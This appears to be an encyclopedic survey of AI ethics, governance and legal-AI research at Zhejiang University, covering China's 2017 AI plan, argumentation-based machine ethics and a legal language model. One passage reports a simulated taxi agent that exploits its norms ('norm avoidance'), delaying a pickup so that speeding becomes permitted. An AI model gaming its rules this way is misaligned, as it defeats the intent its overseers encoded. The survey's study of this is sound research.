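# Zhejiang University's research on AI ethics and governance, 2017 to 2025

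## Pan Yunhe's "AI 2.0" and the national plan of 2017

Zhejiang University is a public research university in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province in eastern China. Three of its units have worked on AI ethics and governance. The Institute of Artificial Intelligence is a group of computer scientists, some of whom have advised the central government. The School of Philosophy does formal work on machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when choosing an action. The Guanghua Law School does legal research on AI. The university's link to national AI policy starts with Pan Yunhe, who ran the Institute and later the university.

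Pan trained as an architect in Shanghai and took a master's degree in computer science at Zhejiang University in 1981. According to the University of Macau's *Speaker Profile*, he stayed on to teach, later headed the department and the Institute, and was president of the university from 1995 to 2006. He then spent eight years as executive vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a national body that advises the government on technology. His research was in computer-aided design and computer art.

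### The argument for a new stage of AI

"AI 2.0" is Pan's name for a new stage of AI, shaped by the internet, sensors, big data and social demand rather than by the aim of imitating one human mind. He argued for the idea in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), a five-page paper in *Engineering*, the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The paper lists his affiliation as the Academy, not Zhejiang University.

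Pan begins with three failures. In 1973 a British report by James Lighthill dismissed research on robots as worthless. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry set out to build a "fifth-generation" computer that could reason over stored knowledge, and by 1992 it had spent 850 million dollars without solving the key technical problems. In 1984 researchers began writing all of human common sense by hand into an encyclopedia called Cyc, which search engines and web data later overtook. Pan attributes all three failures to a mismatch between AI and the information environment around it. He writes that research drives the field, but that the information environment and the social goals that come with it always drive it more strongly.

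Cyc fits that diagnosis well, since its builders typed in knowledge that machines could soon gather from the web. The other two cases fit less well. Pan says of the Lighthill report that AI was still in its infancy, and he concludes from Japan's case that software should lead and hardware should follow. Still, the next step of his argument depends on the diagnosis, because he reasons that if the environment determines what AI can do, a changed environment calls for a different kind of AI.

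Pan sees four such changes. Phones, sensors and wearable devices have spread so far that "cyberspace" now counts as a third space beside the physical world and human society. Demand for AI comes less from academic curiosity and more from cities, hospitals, transport and factories. Researchers now aim to build systems that combine machines, people and networks, as well as to simulate human intelligence on a computer. Data now arrives in bulk from sensors and in many media at once.

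From these changes he derives five research directions:

- Big-data intelligence turns large amounts of data into usable knowledge. Pan's example is AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind that beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016.
- Crowd intelligence organises many people over the internet to solve a problem. In the online game EyeWire, 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries helped to map nerve cells in the retina.
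- Cross-media intelligence learns and reasons over text, images, sound and video together, as in programs that write a description of a video.
- Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence joins a person and a machine so that the pair does better than either alone. Exoskeletons and surgery shared between surgeon and machine are among Pan's cases.
- Autonomous-intelligent systems are machines that act on their own, such as driverless vehicles. Pan prefers these to robots that copy animals, and points to the American military's four-legged "mechanical mule", a trial after which it went back to unmanned combat vehicles.

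### Risk and control in the 2016 paper

Pan reports warnings from "several famous scientists" that AI could end the human race or overtake people within a century, though both of his references are to news stories about Stephen Hawking. He addresses only whether machines will surpass people, and writes that they may do so in specialised fields but are unlikely to in general intelligence within the next 60 years. That forecast already looks much too long. By December 2026, ten years into that span, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

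Two of his technical preferences bear on control, although he does not present them that way. One is explainability, the degree to which a developer can give reasons for a system's output that the people affected can follow and contest. Pan complains that deep-learning models are hard to explain and do not generalise well, and he wants AI 2.0 to combine learning from data with guidance from existing knowledge. *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2017), an editorial published a few weeks later, describes the coming AI as "more explainable, robust, open, and general". Pan treats explainability there as a mark of good engineering and does not discuss the people who might want to contest a decision.

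Pan also prefers people and machines working together to machines working alone. He gives performance as the reason, summed up as "1 + 1 > 2". He does not argue that this design would help people keep control of AI, though someone worried about losing control might favour it for that reason.

None of the five directions concerns ethics, law or the safety of AI. Pan mentions safety only briefly, as a property that crowd platforms should have and as a benefit for drivers. He comes closest to governance at the end, where he suggests that scientists and think tanks from different countries cooperate in the "appropriate development" of the technology.

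### From the Academy's study to the State Council

The paper came out at the end of December 2016, more than a year after the policy work behind it began. The fullest account of that work with dates comes from an insider, Wu Fei, a computer scientist and colleague of Pan's at the university, in his slides for a research-funding meeting, *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展* (roughly, "Convergence drives innovation in AI") (Wu, 2019).

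According to Wu's chronology, Pan discussed AI 2.0 with two fellow academicians, Xu Kuangdi and Zhou Ji, in July 2015. On 21 December 2015 the Academy approved a major consulting project under Pan, the "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China". At the project's opening in Beijing on 22 March 2016, officials urged the group to put results to use as they came, or "lay eggs along the way", rather than wait for the end of the study. So the group wrote a proposal for a national AI 2.0 research programme and sent it to the government in mid-May. On 17 July it met in Shanghai to hear the central leadership's written reply.

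According to a Fudan University notice, *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), the Ministry of Science and Technology commissioned the Academy to draw up a strategy for AI development to 2030, and the Academy hosted the founding meeting of the strategy's expert committee on 1 September 2016. The notice does not mention Pan, but it lists the same research directions. According to Wu, the draft then went through a leading group on science reform, an executive meeting of the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Standing Committee of the Politburo. The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, the national AI strategy, on 20 July 2017.

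Creemers, Webster and colleagues translated the plan into English within two weeks (*Full Translation*, 2017). Their translation can be compared directly with Pan's paper, and Wu's slides list the head of each study group that came between the paper and the plan.

| Direction in Pan's 2016 paper | Head of the Academy's study group | Term in the 2017 plan, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Big-data-based intelligence | Pan Yunhe, Zhejiang University | Big data intelligence |
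| Internet crowd intelligence | Li Wei, Beihang University | Swarm intelligence |
| Cross-media intelligence | Gao Wen, Peking University | Cross-medium intelligence |
| Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University | Hybrid enhanced intelligence |
| Autonomous-intelligent systems | Wu Cheng, Tsinghua University | Autonomous intelligence systems |

The five directions match the plan almost exactly, and the differences in wording mostly come from translation. All five appear together in the plan's goals for 2020. They also head its list of eight basic theories, where the State Council added advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. The plan's explanation of why AI has entered a new stage is similar too, with the mobile internet, big data, sensor networks and social demand as the causes. The Ministry of Science and Technology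 still organised its flagship AI programme around the five directions in its *2020年度项目申报指南*, the 2020 call for proposals, which offered 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks.

Wu's slides document that Pan led the study that produced the proposal, and the texts show that his five directions went into the plan. The stronger claim, that he played a "pivotal role" in drafting the plan itself, comes from the publisher's biographical note to his book *Research on the Fundamentals and Applications of the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of the same study. The claim is plausible, but such notes are written to recommend the author, and the plan does not name its drafters.

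The study belonged to the Academy, and its leaders came from a dozen or so institutions. Wu lists 17 heads and deputy heads of the groups, five of them from Zhejiang University: Pan, Chen Chun, Tan Jianrong, Sun Youxian and Li Lanjuan. No other institution had more than two. The university also helped spread the idea. Pan edited *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering*, whose copyright the university holds jointly with Springer, and the journal ran special issues on AI 2.0 in January 2017 and January 2018. His editorials there, including *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2018), name both the university and the Academy.

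### Ethics, law and safety in the plan

The State Council went well beyond the paper. It set targets for the size of the AI industry, tied AI to national defence, and attached goals for rules to each of the plan's three dates:

- By 2020, China was to have first ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas of AI.
- By 2025, it was to have an initial system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies, and the ability to assess and control the security of AI.
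- By 2030, that system of laws, norms and policies was to be more complete.

The detail comes late in the document, among the "guarantee measures", next to tax breaks and technical standards. On law, the State Council called for research on civil and criminal responsibility, privacy and property, and for a system for tracing what an AI did and holding someone to account. Safety rules were to come first for self-driving vehicles and service robots, because these were closest to practical use. On ethics, it wanted a code of conduct for people who design AI products, a "multi-level judgment structure" for moral questions, which the plan does not explain, and an ethical framework for cooperation between people and computers.

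A separate passage on supervision covers the whole life of a system, from algorithm design to use, and provides for both holding designers accountable and supervising applications. Regulators were to monitor employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and to punish data abuse and breaches of privacy. They were also to develop tests for properties including risk, uncertainty and interpretability. Interpretability is the only point where Pan's technical aim of explainable AI clearly overlaps with the government's aim of oversight.

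These provisions are partly meant to promote AI. The ethics passage appears under a heading about laws and norms that "promote the development of AI", and the rules for self-driving vehicles are meant to prepare for rapid use. The origin of the provisions is less clear. The Academy's study had seven groups: one for each of Pan's five directions, one for applications and one to combine the results. None had ethics or law as its subject. Someone may have raised those subjects within a group, or the ministries may have added them later, but Wu's chronology does not cover this.

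### The Strategic Advisory Committee

The plan also called for a committee of experts to advise on carrying it out. The Ministry of Science and Technology announced this Strategic Advisory Committee on 15 November 2017, with Pan at its head. Murphy, a translator at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compiled profiles of the 27 members. They were Pan, 16 other academicians, three researchers, two professors and five people from industry. Chen Chun, Pan's deputy in the big-data group of the Academy's study, was the only other member from Zhejiang University.

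Nine of the 27 committee members on Murphy's list also appear on Wu's list of study leaders. They are all six group heads from the Academy's study and three of their deputies. To a fair extent, the people who had proposed the programme went on to advise the government about it. This gave the committee continuity and technical knowledge, but it also made the committee unlikely to question the five directions.

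Wang Zhigang, who soon became science minister, described the job as giving advice on "major deployments" in AI. Min Wanli, one of the industry members, told a newspaper that it concerned the AI industry in particular. Neither description includes ethics. Murphy found press reports of only two events that the full committee attended: the launch in November 2017, and a conference of the office that coordinates the plan across 15 ministries and commissions, on 15 February 2019. Advisers can work without meeting in full or telling the press, so the short list is weak evidence of how much influence they had.

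### Wu Fei and the 2020 paper

Wu Fei carried on Pan's programme inside the university. Zhejiang University's newsroom profile *Prof. WU Fei* (2022) lists him as director of the Institute of Artificial Intelligence, a post Pan once held, and describes his textbooks and a six-university course that teaches AI to students of other subjects. He also co-wrote *Challenges and opportunities* (Zhuang, Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a review in the first special issue. Like the 2016 paper, it argued for combining data with human knowledge, to make AI more explainable and robust.

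Wu and Pan's joint work did not immediately reflect the plan's call for ethics research. In December 2017, five months after the plan's release, the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research, gathered 54 experts in Changsha to discuss which AI research to fund. Wu, Pan and 14 co-authors reported the results in *人工智能的回顾与展望* ("Artificial intelligence: review and future opportunities") (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2018). They compared deep learning to a black box, called it easy to attack and hard to explain, and proposed 19 directions for funding over the next five years, ranging from brain signals to quantum machine learning and the control of factories. Ethics is not among them, although a forum on basic theory and manufacturing was perhaps not the obvious place for it.

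Ethics comes up in "Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China", which Wu, Pan and co-authors from universities and companies published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in June 2020. According to *A Panorama of AI in China*, a summary from the University of Science and Technology of China, the paper lists ethical problems as one of three main obstacles to the wide use of AI in the country, along with a shortage of skilled people and an immature industry. It proposes to train more people, support basic research and "standardize" AI ethics. Synced's summary, *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020), lists the same three challenges. The summaries suggest that Wu, Pan and their co-authors saw ethics as an obstacle to AI's use that common standards could remove. Neither summary reports which norms they had in mind or who should set them.

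Four years later, Wu and Pan were the corresponding authors of *知识引导下生成式模型协同合作与联合进化* ("Knowledge-Empowered, Collaborative, and Co-Evolving AI Models"; Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a long review of what should follow large language models. Security and privacy form one of the four main challenges it covers. When several organisations train a model together without pooling their raw data, an attacker may still reconstruct some of that data from the updates they exchange, or poison the shared model with false updates. Adding noise protects privacy but makes the model worse. The review also discusses explainability, and one of its examples is a framework in which AI agents follow written operating procedures and check intermediate results, much as human experts would. For future research, it recommends robots and other embodied AI, brain-like AI, alternatives to the transformer (the standard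 design of language models), and the use of large models to generate small ones. It mentions "responsible" AI briefly under the brain-like heading, but does not develop the 2020 call for ethical standards.

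## Machine ethics at the School of Philosophy

Wu and Pan called for common ethical standards, but people who accept the same standards can still disagree about a case. Liao Beishui, of the university's School of Philosophy, studies how a machine should act when people disagree. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) asked how a machine can combine the moral views of its "stakeholders", such as its user, its manufacturer and the law. Marija Slavkovik works at the University of Bergen and Leendert van der Torre at the University of Luxembourg.

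The researchers propose giving each stakeholder a software stand-in, or "avatar", inside the machine. Together the avatars form a "moral council" that serves as the machine's conscience. If all the stakeholders consider an available action ethical, the machine takes it, and if not, the avatars argue the matter out. The researchers reject majority voting because it ignores the reasons behind people's opinions, and a fixed ranking of stakeholders because it lets the same party win every time.

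### The smart home and the teenager

Their example comes from a collection of dilemmas hosted at Bergen. A family's house has internal cameras and monitors its air quality. It detects marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police.

Each stakeholder supplies norms, which are formal rules saying what should be done, or what counts as what, in given circumstances. Each norm carries a label for the value behind it:

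- The parents hold that a child who smokes marijuana is behaving badly (health), that someone should tell the parents about bad behaviour (responsibility), and that once they know, nobody should call the police (autonomy).
- The manufacturer wants to do good to its consumers (good to consumers) and to obey the law (legality). It also holds that doing good to consumers means not reporting them to the police unless the law requires it (privacy).
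- Under the law, a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally (health and legality), and illegal behaviour calls for an alert to the police (legality).

The child adds a claim, which has no value label, that nobody can infer that the smoking is illegal if it is for a medical purpose. Liao and his co-authors build five arguments from these norms, the child's claim and what the sensors detect.

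| Argument | Source | Content | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Do not alert the police, because the parents will know and can deal with it | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | Law | Alert the police, because the behaviour is illegal | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | Do not alert the police, because that would not do good to a consumer | Good to consumers, privacy |
| D | Child | Medical smoking does not count as illegal | None |
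| E | Observation | The smoking is recreational | None |

The next step is to record which arguments attack which. A and C each attack B, and B attacks both of them, because B's conclusion contradicts theirs. D attacks B's step from "smoking" to "illegal" rather than its conclusion. E attacks D's assumption that the purpose is medical. Together, the arguments and attacks form an argumentation framework.

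The test for which arguments can be accepted together comes from a theory that P. M. Dung published in 1995. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and an admissible set that also contains every argument it defends is a complete extension. A preferred extension is a complete extension that no larger complete extension contains.

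In the smart home, nothing attacks E, so every complete extension includes it. E defeats D, which removes the child's objection to B. A and C both attack B, and B attacks them back, so {B, E} is admissible. {A, C, E} is also admissible, because A and C do not attack each other. These two sets are the preferred extensions. The grounded extension, a more cautious test, is the smallest complete extension. Here it contains only E, so it does not settle whether the house should call the police.

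To choose between the two, Liao and colleagues compare the values behind them. They assume an order of importance: legality, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and, last, health. The extension {B, E} carries legality and health. The extension {A, C, E} carries the other four values and health. There are two ways to turn a ranking of single values into a ranking of sets:

- Under the democratic rule, set V is at least as good as set W if, for every value in W, V has a value that ranks at least as high.
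- Under the elitist rule, V is at least as good as W if W has some value that every value in V at least equals.

The democratic rule selects {B, E} because that set contains legality, which ranks above every value in the other set. The house therefore calls the police. The elitist rule leaves a tie because both sets contain health, the lowest value of all, so each has a value that ranks no higher than anything in the other.

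The names of the rules are misleading. When all the values stand in a single order, as here, the democratic rule compares only the highest value in each set, and the elitist rule compares only the lowest. Nobody votes under the democratic rule, and one top-ranked value beats any number of lower ones. With legality at the top, the democratic rule favours the law whenever one of the law's arguments survives, which is close to the fixed ranking that the method was meant to avoid. The results also depend heavily on how somebody labels the norms. The elitist rule produces a tie here, but if the parents had not labelled their first norm with "health", the lowest value in their set would have been "good to consumers", and the rule would have kept the police out.

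### What the house can explain, and what it takes for granted

The system can explain its choice by retracing these steps. It should alert the police because a child is smoking marijuana, which counts as illegal, and illegal behaviour calls for an alert. It accepts B because B defeats A and C, while E defeats D. It prefers {B, E} to the alternative because of the value order and the democratic rule. The explanation is contrastive because the family also learns which other set of arguments was available and why it was rejected. Liao and colleagues argue that a formal proof of a machine's behaviour may satisfy a regulator but does not explain that behaviour to ordinary people. They connect their approach to the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

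This goes further than Pan's call for more explainable learning systems, because the parents could use the explanation to contest a particular step. They could argue that the smoking was medical, or that privacy should outrank legality. But they would not learn why legality ranked first, because the system takes the ranking as given.

Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply the values and their order when approving a product for sale, and suggest that users could set the order themselves in systems that cannot do much damage. They name the choice of the order as an open problem, which may need a further layer of argument. Fairness is another open problem, because a user who writes norms last, after seeing everyone else's, can tailor them to win.

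Other assumptions are just as demanding. Manufacturers and users have to write down their norms in a form that nobody has yet worked out, and the values they choose have to stay fixed for the life of the system. The machine also has to turn sensor readings into the right propositions, which can be hard. Argument E, for example, depends on an observation that the smoking is not medical, which a camera cannot easily tell. The five arguments also leave out the manufacturer's duty to obey the law. Its privacy norm has an exception for reports that the law requires, so on a plain reading the manufacturer might have sided with the police. The outcome would have been the same, because the parents' argument would still oppose the law's.

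The smart home is also the only case in the 2019 paper. It shows that the definitions can be used together to reach an answer, but not that real families, companies and lawyers could write such norms or would accept the result.

### Priorities learned from ethicists

Another of Liao's projects offers one possible source of priorities. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) adds a way for a robot that helps an elderly person to justify what it does. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, in Connecticut, had already developed the robot with their collaborators. It chooses actions using a principle produced by a program called GenEth, which generalises from pairs of actions where ethicists agree which is better.

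The robot has six possible actions and seven duties. For each situation, a decision tree scores each action on each duty, from +2 (satisfies it a lot) to −2 (violates it a lot). In the worked example, it is time for the patient's medicine, the robot has given a reminder, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. Reminding again and trying to engage the patient satisfy no duty, so they are ruled out. The scores of the other four actions differ on four duties.

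| Action | Stay ready for work | Minimise harm | Do good to the patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that an overseer will hear of the refusal | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Go back to waiting for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The learned principle has ten clauses. Each clause sets the minimum difference in score on each duty that makes one action preferable to another. Warning is preferable to notifying because the two differ only on autonomy, where notifying is worse. Warning is also preferable to charging, under a clause that requires a score at least one point higher on minimising harm.

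Liao and colleagues turn this into arguments. The argument for an action assumes that its ethical consequences are acceptable, and a preferable action attacks that assumption. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so the robot warns. Each of the other three actions provides an attack on charging. The robot can cite the attack from warning to explain that it did not charge because avoiding harm to the patient matters more here than keeping the battery ready, even at some cost to autonomy. Liao and colleagues also prove that this method accepts exactly the actions that the robot's original procedure could choose. Without this match, an explanation added afterwards could be plausible but have no connection to the real decision.

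They also deal with conflicting sensor readings. Suppose the robot perceives that its battery is both low and full, and also that the battery is faulty. The inference from "full" to "not low" holds only for a normal battery, so the fault defeats it, and the robot concludes that the battery is low.

The explanation includes only the scores and the clauses. It gives no reason why warning counts against the patient's good while going back to waiting counts for it, which looks odd when the patient has just refused medicine. It also doesn't trace a clause back to the cases behind it, a step that Liao and colleagues leave to future work. But because the clauses are visible, people can criticize them. For example, the clause that ranks warning above charging sets no limit on how much autonomy the patient may lose, and a patient might well object to that.

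### The Jiminy Advisor

Ethicists can supply an order of values when they agree, but stakeholders with opposed interests may never agree on one. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) therefore dropped the fixed order. Slavkovik and van der Torre were again co-authors, and van der Torre now listed the School of Philosophy as a second affiliation.

The new version separates norms into those that impose duties, those that grant permissions, and those that classify facts, such as "a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there". Facts and classifications override duties because a duty cannot change what is true, and permissions override duties because they express exceptions.

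The running example is a smart speaker that has picked up signs of a threat to many lives. The law requires the device to behave lawfully and businesses in Norway to comply with the GDPR. The user wants the speaker to protect privacy but also to report grave dangers. The manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission if it detects such a danger. The advisory component, called Jiminy, looks for a conflict between duties at four levels and ranks the stakeholders only at the last level.

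| Level | What Jiminy considers | Result for the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each stakeholder's arguments separately | The law, the manufacturer and the user each want something different, and every pair conflicts |
| 2 | All the arguments together | Either collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy |
| 3 | All the norms together, so that one argument can draw on several stakeholders | Three incompatible sets of duties |
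| 4 | Rules that rank the stakeholders in this context | Obey the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR |

In this case, level 3 adds a conflict. The manufacturer's norm that registration counts as doing business in Norway combines with the law's norm about businesses there to create a new duty to comply with the GDPR, which conflicts with collecting data without permission. In a variant, Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a permission not to protect privacy. The same combination then resolves all the conflicts at level 3, and the speaker obeys the law and reports the threat, although no one has ranked the parties.

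At level 4, the ranking depends on the facts. The law takes priority over the manufacturer when a device collects data. The law also takes priority over the user when there is a critical danger, but otherwise the user takes priority. A further condition prevents stakeholders from using their own disputed reading of the situation to trigger a ranking that favours them.

This improves on the 2019 work because who prevails can change with the situation, and some conflicts are settled without a ranking. But somebody still has to write the ranking rules, which Liao and colleagues take as given. The modeller also decides which duties contradict each other, and this matters a great deal in the speaker example. The final advice there is to comply with the GDPR, a data protection law, and not to protect the user's privacy. This strange combination is possible because the example defines obeying the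 law and protecting privacy as contraries, but defines the GDPR duty as contrary only to collecting data without permission.

Jiminy also requires stakeholders to foresee the sensitive situations, although they can amend their norms later, as legislators do. The number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially from one level to the next. For a self-driving car, Liao and colleagues suggest starting at level 1 and using the best answer available when time runs out. If conflicts remain after level 4, Jiminy may have to leave the choice to the machine.

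### A taxi that learns from Jiminy

The most concrete test of the idea so far comes from Luxembourg. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis supervised by van der Torre, Alcaraz (2026) adapted Jiminy to train a program by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error with numerical rewards. Alcaraz found the original hard to use for this because it needs a lot of computation while the machine is running, and because it judges actions in advance and so cannot learn from their results. It also stores every stakeholder's reasoning inside the device, which might deter a manufacturer that wants to keep its own reasoning secret.

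In Alcaraz's version, the avatars judge the result of each action, but only during training. They debate one norm at a time and ask whether the situation creates an exception to it. A taxi company's avatar might argue that taxis may stop on the road to pick someone up, and the avatar for law enforcement might reply that there is a parking space nearby. If no exception applies and the program has broken the norm, it receives a violation signal, separate from its ordinary reward. The program learns to predict both signals. To choose an action, it finds the options with the fewest expected violations and picks the one with the highest expected reward. Because the signals are separate, no reward can outweigh a violation when a compliant action is available.

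Alcaraz tried this with a simulated taxi on a ten-by-ten grid, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, the taxi scored 77 of the 79 points possible without a violation. In a variant that did not penalise it for waiting before it had a passenger, it reached the maximum of 140.5, again without a violation. When a version of the program allowed one violation, the taxi took a short cut across the pavement for a higher reward.

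So a program can learn to follow norms that several parties have argued over, at least in a very small world with two stakeholders and three norms. The trials compared the two versions of Alcaraz's program with each other but did not include the original Jiminy. Designers still had to write the taxi's norms and exceptions by hand. The thesis also proposes an algorithm that learns exceptions from records of behaviour, but it needs the norm itself as input. Alcaraz suggests that a large language model could extract the relevant facts from images or text, though this would take more computing power.

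The perfect score in the second variant also revealed a problem. The norms allowed the taxi to speed when it was running late, defined as having a passenger in the evening. The taxi therefore waited until evening to fetch its passenger so that it could speed. It broke no rule, and every avatar's arguments supported that verdict. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and devotes a later chapter to ways of limiting it.

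## Legal research at the Guanghua Law School

Wei Bin, a professor at the Guanghua Law School, studies whether AI can follow courts' procedures for arguing about norms and their exceptions. Zhejiang University lists formal argumentation among Wei's research fields, and Wei, like Liao, uses the basic idea of arguments that attack and defend one another. Others at the school study how the law should govern AI.

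### Reasons that a party can contest

Wei (2022), in *法律论证人工智能研究的非形式逻辑转向* ("The turn to informal logic in AI research on legal argument"), takes five "critical questions" for testing expert testimony from the logician Douglas Walton. If an expert tells a court that a signature is a forgery, the other side may have no proof that it is genuine, but can still ask whether the expert is competent, works in the right field, said something that implies forgery, is honest, and has evidence. Legal arguments are defeasible, which means that new information can defeat a conclusion that was reasonable before. The burden of proof also shifts. Once the claimant's evidence meets the required standard, the defendant has to produce evidence, and if that also meets the standard, the burden returns to the claimant.

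A party can take part in this only if it knows the premises and steps behind the conclusion. A purely statistical model does not supply them, because it picks the outcome that best fits patterns in past cases. A defendant who learns that the model predicts a fraud conviction therefore has no premise to dispute. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) warn in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* that this opacity undermines the legitimacy of automated decisions, because the people affected often get no meaningful explanation.

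Wei also criticises an older kind of AI that does use explicit arguments. These systems accept any argument that nothing attacks, which is why the smart home in Liao's example accepted that the teenager's smoking was recreational. A court has to consider whether evidence is credible even when nobody challenges it. Judges also tend to think of arguments as strong or weak, whereas the older systems only accept or reject them.

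Wei's remedy is to give AI the argument patterns that lawyers use, each with its own critical questions, along with rules for courtroom dialogue and diagrams of how premises combine. Under Article 14 of China's Criminal Law, for example, an intentional crime requires that the person knew the act would harm society, that they hoped for the harm or allowed it, and that the conduct amounts to a crime. Defeating any of these three premises defeats the charge, but disproving only that the defendant hoped for the harm does not, because allowing it also satisfies the second premise. Wei also suggests that software could use such diagrams to flag possible miscarriages of justice, since a conviction that depends on one uncorroborated piece of evidence, such as a confession, has a recognisable structure.

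Wei classifies the first four questions about an expert as attacks on the step from opinion to conclusion, but seems wrong to classify the fifth, about evidence, as an attack on the conclusion itself. Someone who asks for evidence is saying only that the other side has more to prove, not arguing that the signature is genuine, and the shifting burden of proof depends on that difference.

*Plausible reasoning in judicial proof* (Wei, 2025) models proof with ASPIC+, a framework for building arguments from premises and rules. Wei argues that plausibility suits legal reasoning better than probability because lawyers rely on the credibility of sources and the reliability of evidence. But probabilities can also represent doubts about a source, so this reason is not decisive. The better reason for using arguments is probably that they show a party what to question.

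### Helping the judge or replacing the argument

In *司法人工智能融入司法改革的難題與路徑*, an article on AI in court reform, Wei identifies two technical bottlenecks, algorithms that nobody can explain and overfitting. An overfitted model matches its training cases too closely and fails on new ones. Wei recommends that people and machines work together, with judicial staff at the centre. In *法律科技的变革* (2024), a history of legal technology in China, Wei argues that the technology should return to an auxiliary role.

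Wei, Kuang and colleagues (2022) proposed a more ambitious system in *A full-process intelligent trial system for smart court*. The software extracts the main facts, checks pieces of evidence against each other, generates questions during the trial, predicts the judgment and drafts the document. The co-authors came from the law school, the university's computer science college, Alibaba, the provincial electricity company and the Zhejiang Higher People's Court. A system that does this much seems unlikely to stay auxiliary, because a judge who starts from a predicted outcome and a finished draft has to do extra work to disagree with them.

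In *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal argumentation in the age of AI"), Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University accepts that AI can help courts decide similar cases alike, but warns that it can also turn legal argument into a formality and encourage algorithmic discrimination. Wei would presumably answer by pointing to the central role of judicial staff. Whether that is enough depends on how much time and freedom they have to overrule the AI.

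*XAI背景下司法人工智能的可解释性义务研究*, a study of the duty to explain judicial AI, raises a sharper objection to explainable AI in general. Its argument rests on "judicial candour", roughly the duty of judges to be sincere about their reasons. Most explainable AI produces its explanations after the fact, and these may have little to do with how the system reached its result. The study therefore proposes using only models that people can interpret directly for the key steps of a judgment. It would base the duty to explain on the provisions about automated decisions in China's Personal Information Protection Law. The objection applies to language models that write out reasons, but largely not to Wei's argument models, in which the arguments themselves determine the result.

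Wei now has national funding to work on the problem. Zhejiang University's list of new national social science projects, *浙江大学2025年国家社会科学基金年度项目立项名单* (2025), includes Wei's "司法人工智能的可解释性难题研究" ("Research on the problem of explainability in judicial AI", no. 25AFX005). It is the only law project among the university's four key projects for that year. Xu Tianwen, also at the law school, has a younger scholars' project on combining legal language models with theories of legal reasoning. The list gives only titles and numbers, so these grants are evidence only of what the school wants to study.

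### The legal language model LuWen

The university has its own legal language model, called wisdomInterrogatory or LuWen. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) all give Zhejiang University as their affiliation in *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)*. They include Wu Fei of the Institute of Artificial Intelligence and the lead author, Wu Yiquan. Wu Yiquan (2025) presented the model at a University of Hong Kong law seminar as a professor at the Guanghua Law School.

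The team built LuWen in three stages:

- It took Baichuan-7B, a general Chinese model, and trained it further on 200 gigabytes of text, a fifth of it legal. The training adjusts the model to make each next word in the text as probable as possible.
- It then trained the model on 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers. About 30,000 were legal, including consultations, exam questions and court opinions.
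- Finally, it connected the model to a library of laws, cases, textbooks, document templates, exam questions and common legal queries. The system searches the library first by keyword and then by similarity of meaning, and adds what it finds to the user's question.

In the second stage, the team made examples about criminal charges by giving ChatGPT the facts of a case and the charge from the real judgment. ChatGPT then summarised the case, listed the relevant provisions and finally stated the charge. It therefore composed the reasoning when the outcome was already known, and LuWen learned to write in the same form. This closely resembles the after-the-fact explanation that the candour objection is about.

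Wu and colleagues tested the model on 2,490 criminal cases, 2,108 questions from the national judicial exam and three writing tasks with 40 or 50 samples each. The first four rows below show the share of correct answers, and the last three show human ratings on a scale from 20 to 100.

| Task | LuWen | GPT-3.5 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the statute | 35% | 22% | 22% |
| Name the charge | 31% | 12% | 28% |
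| Predict the sentence | 41% | 42% | 44% |
| Judicial exam | 18% | 22% | 11% |
| Summarise a judgment | 71.6 | 67.3 | 47.9 |
| Answer questions about statutes | 84.0 | 38.0 | 44.0 |
| Reason to a decision | 53.7 | 42.7 | 29.2 |

LuWen did best on five of the seven tasks, but it named the wrong charge in more than two thirds of cases. Its exam score is low even though its library contains exam questions and answers from 2016 to 2020. Wu and colleagues do not say whether it had access to them during the test. The models it was compared with are also old (the version of GPT-3.5 is from June 2023), so we can learn almost nothing from the results about how LuWen compares with models available in 2026.

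LuWen's large lead on questions about statutes is the most interesting result. Looking up the law should help most on these questions, and a party can check a cited provision. But the team did not test the model with and without the library, so the extra legal training may explain part of the lead. None of the tests examined whether the reasons LuWen gives reflect how it reached its answer.

### Human-centred governance

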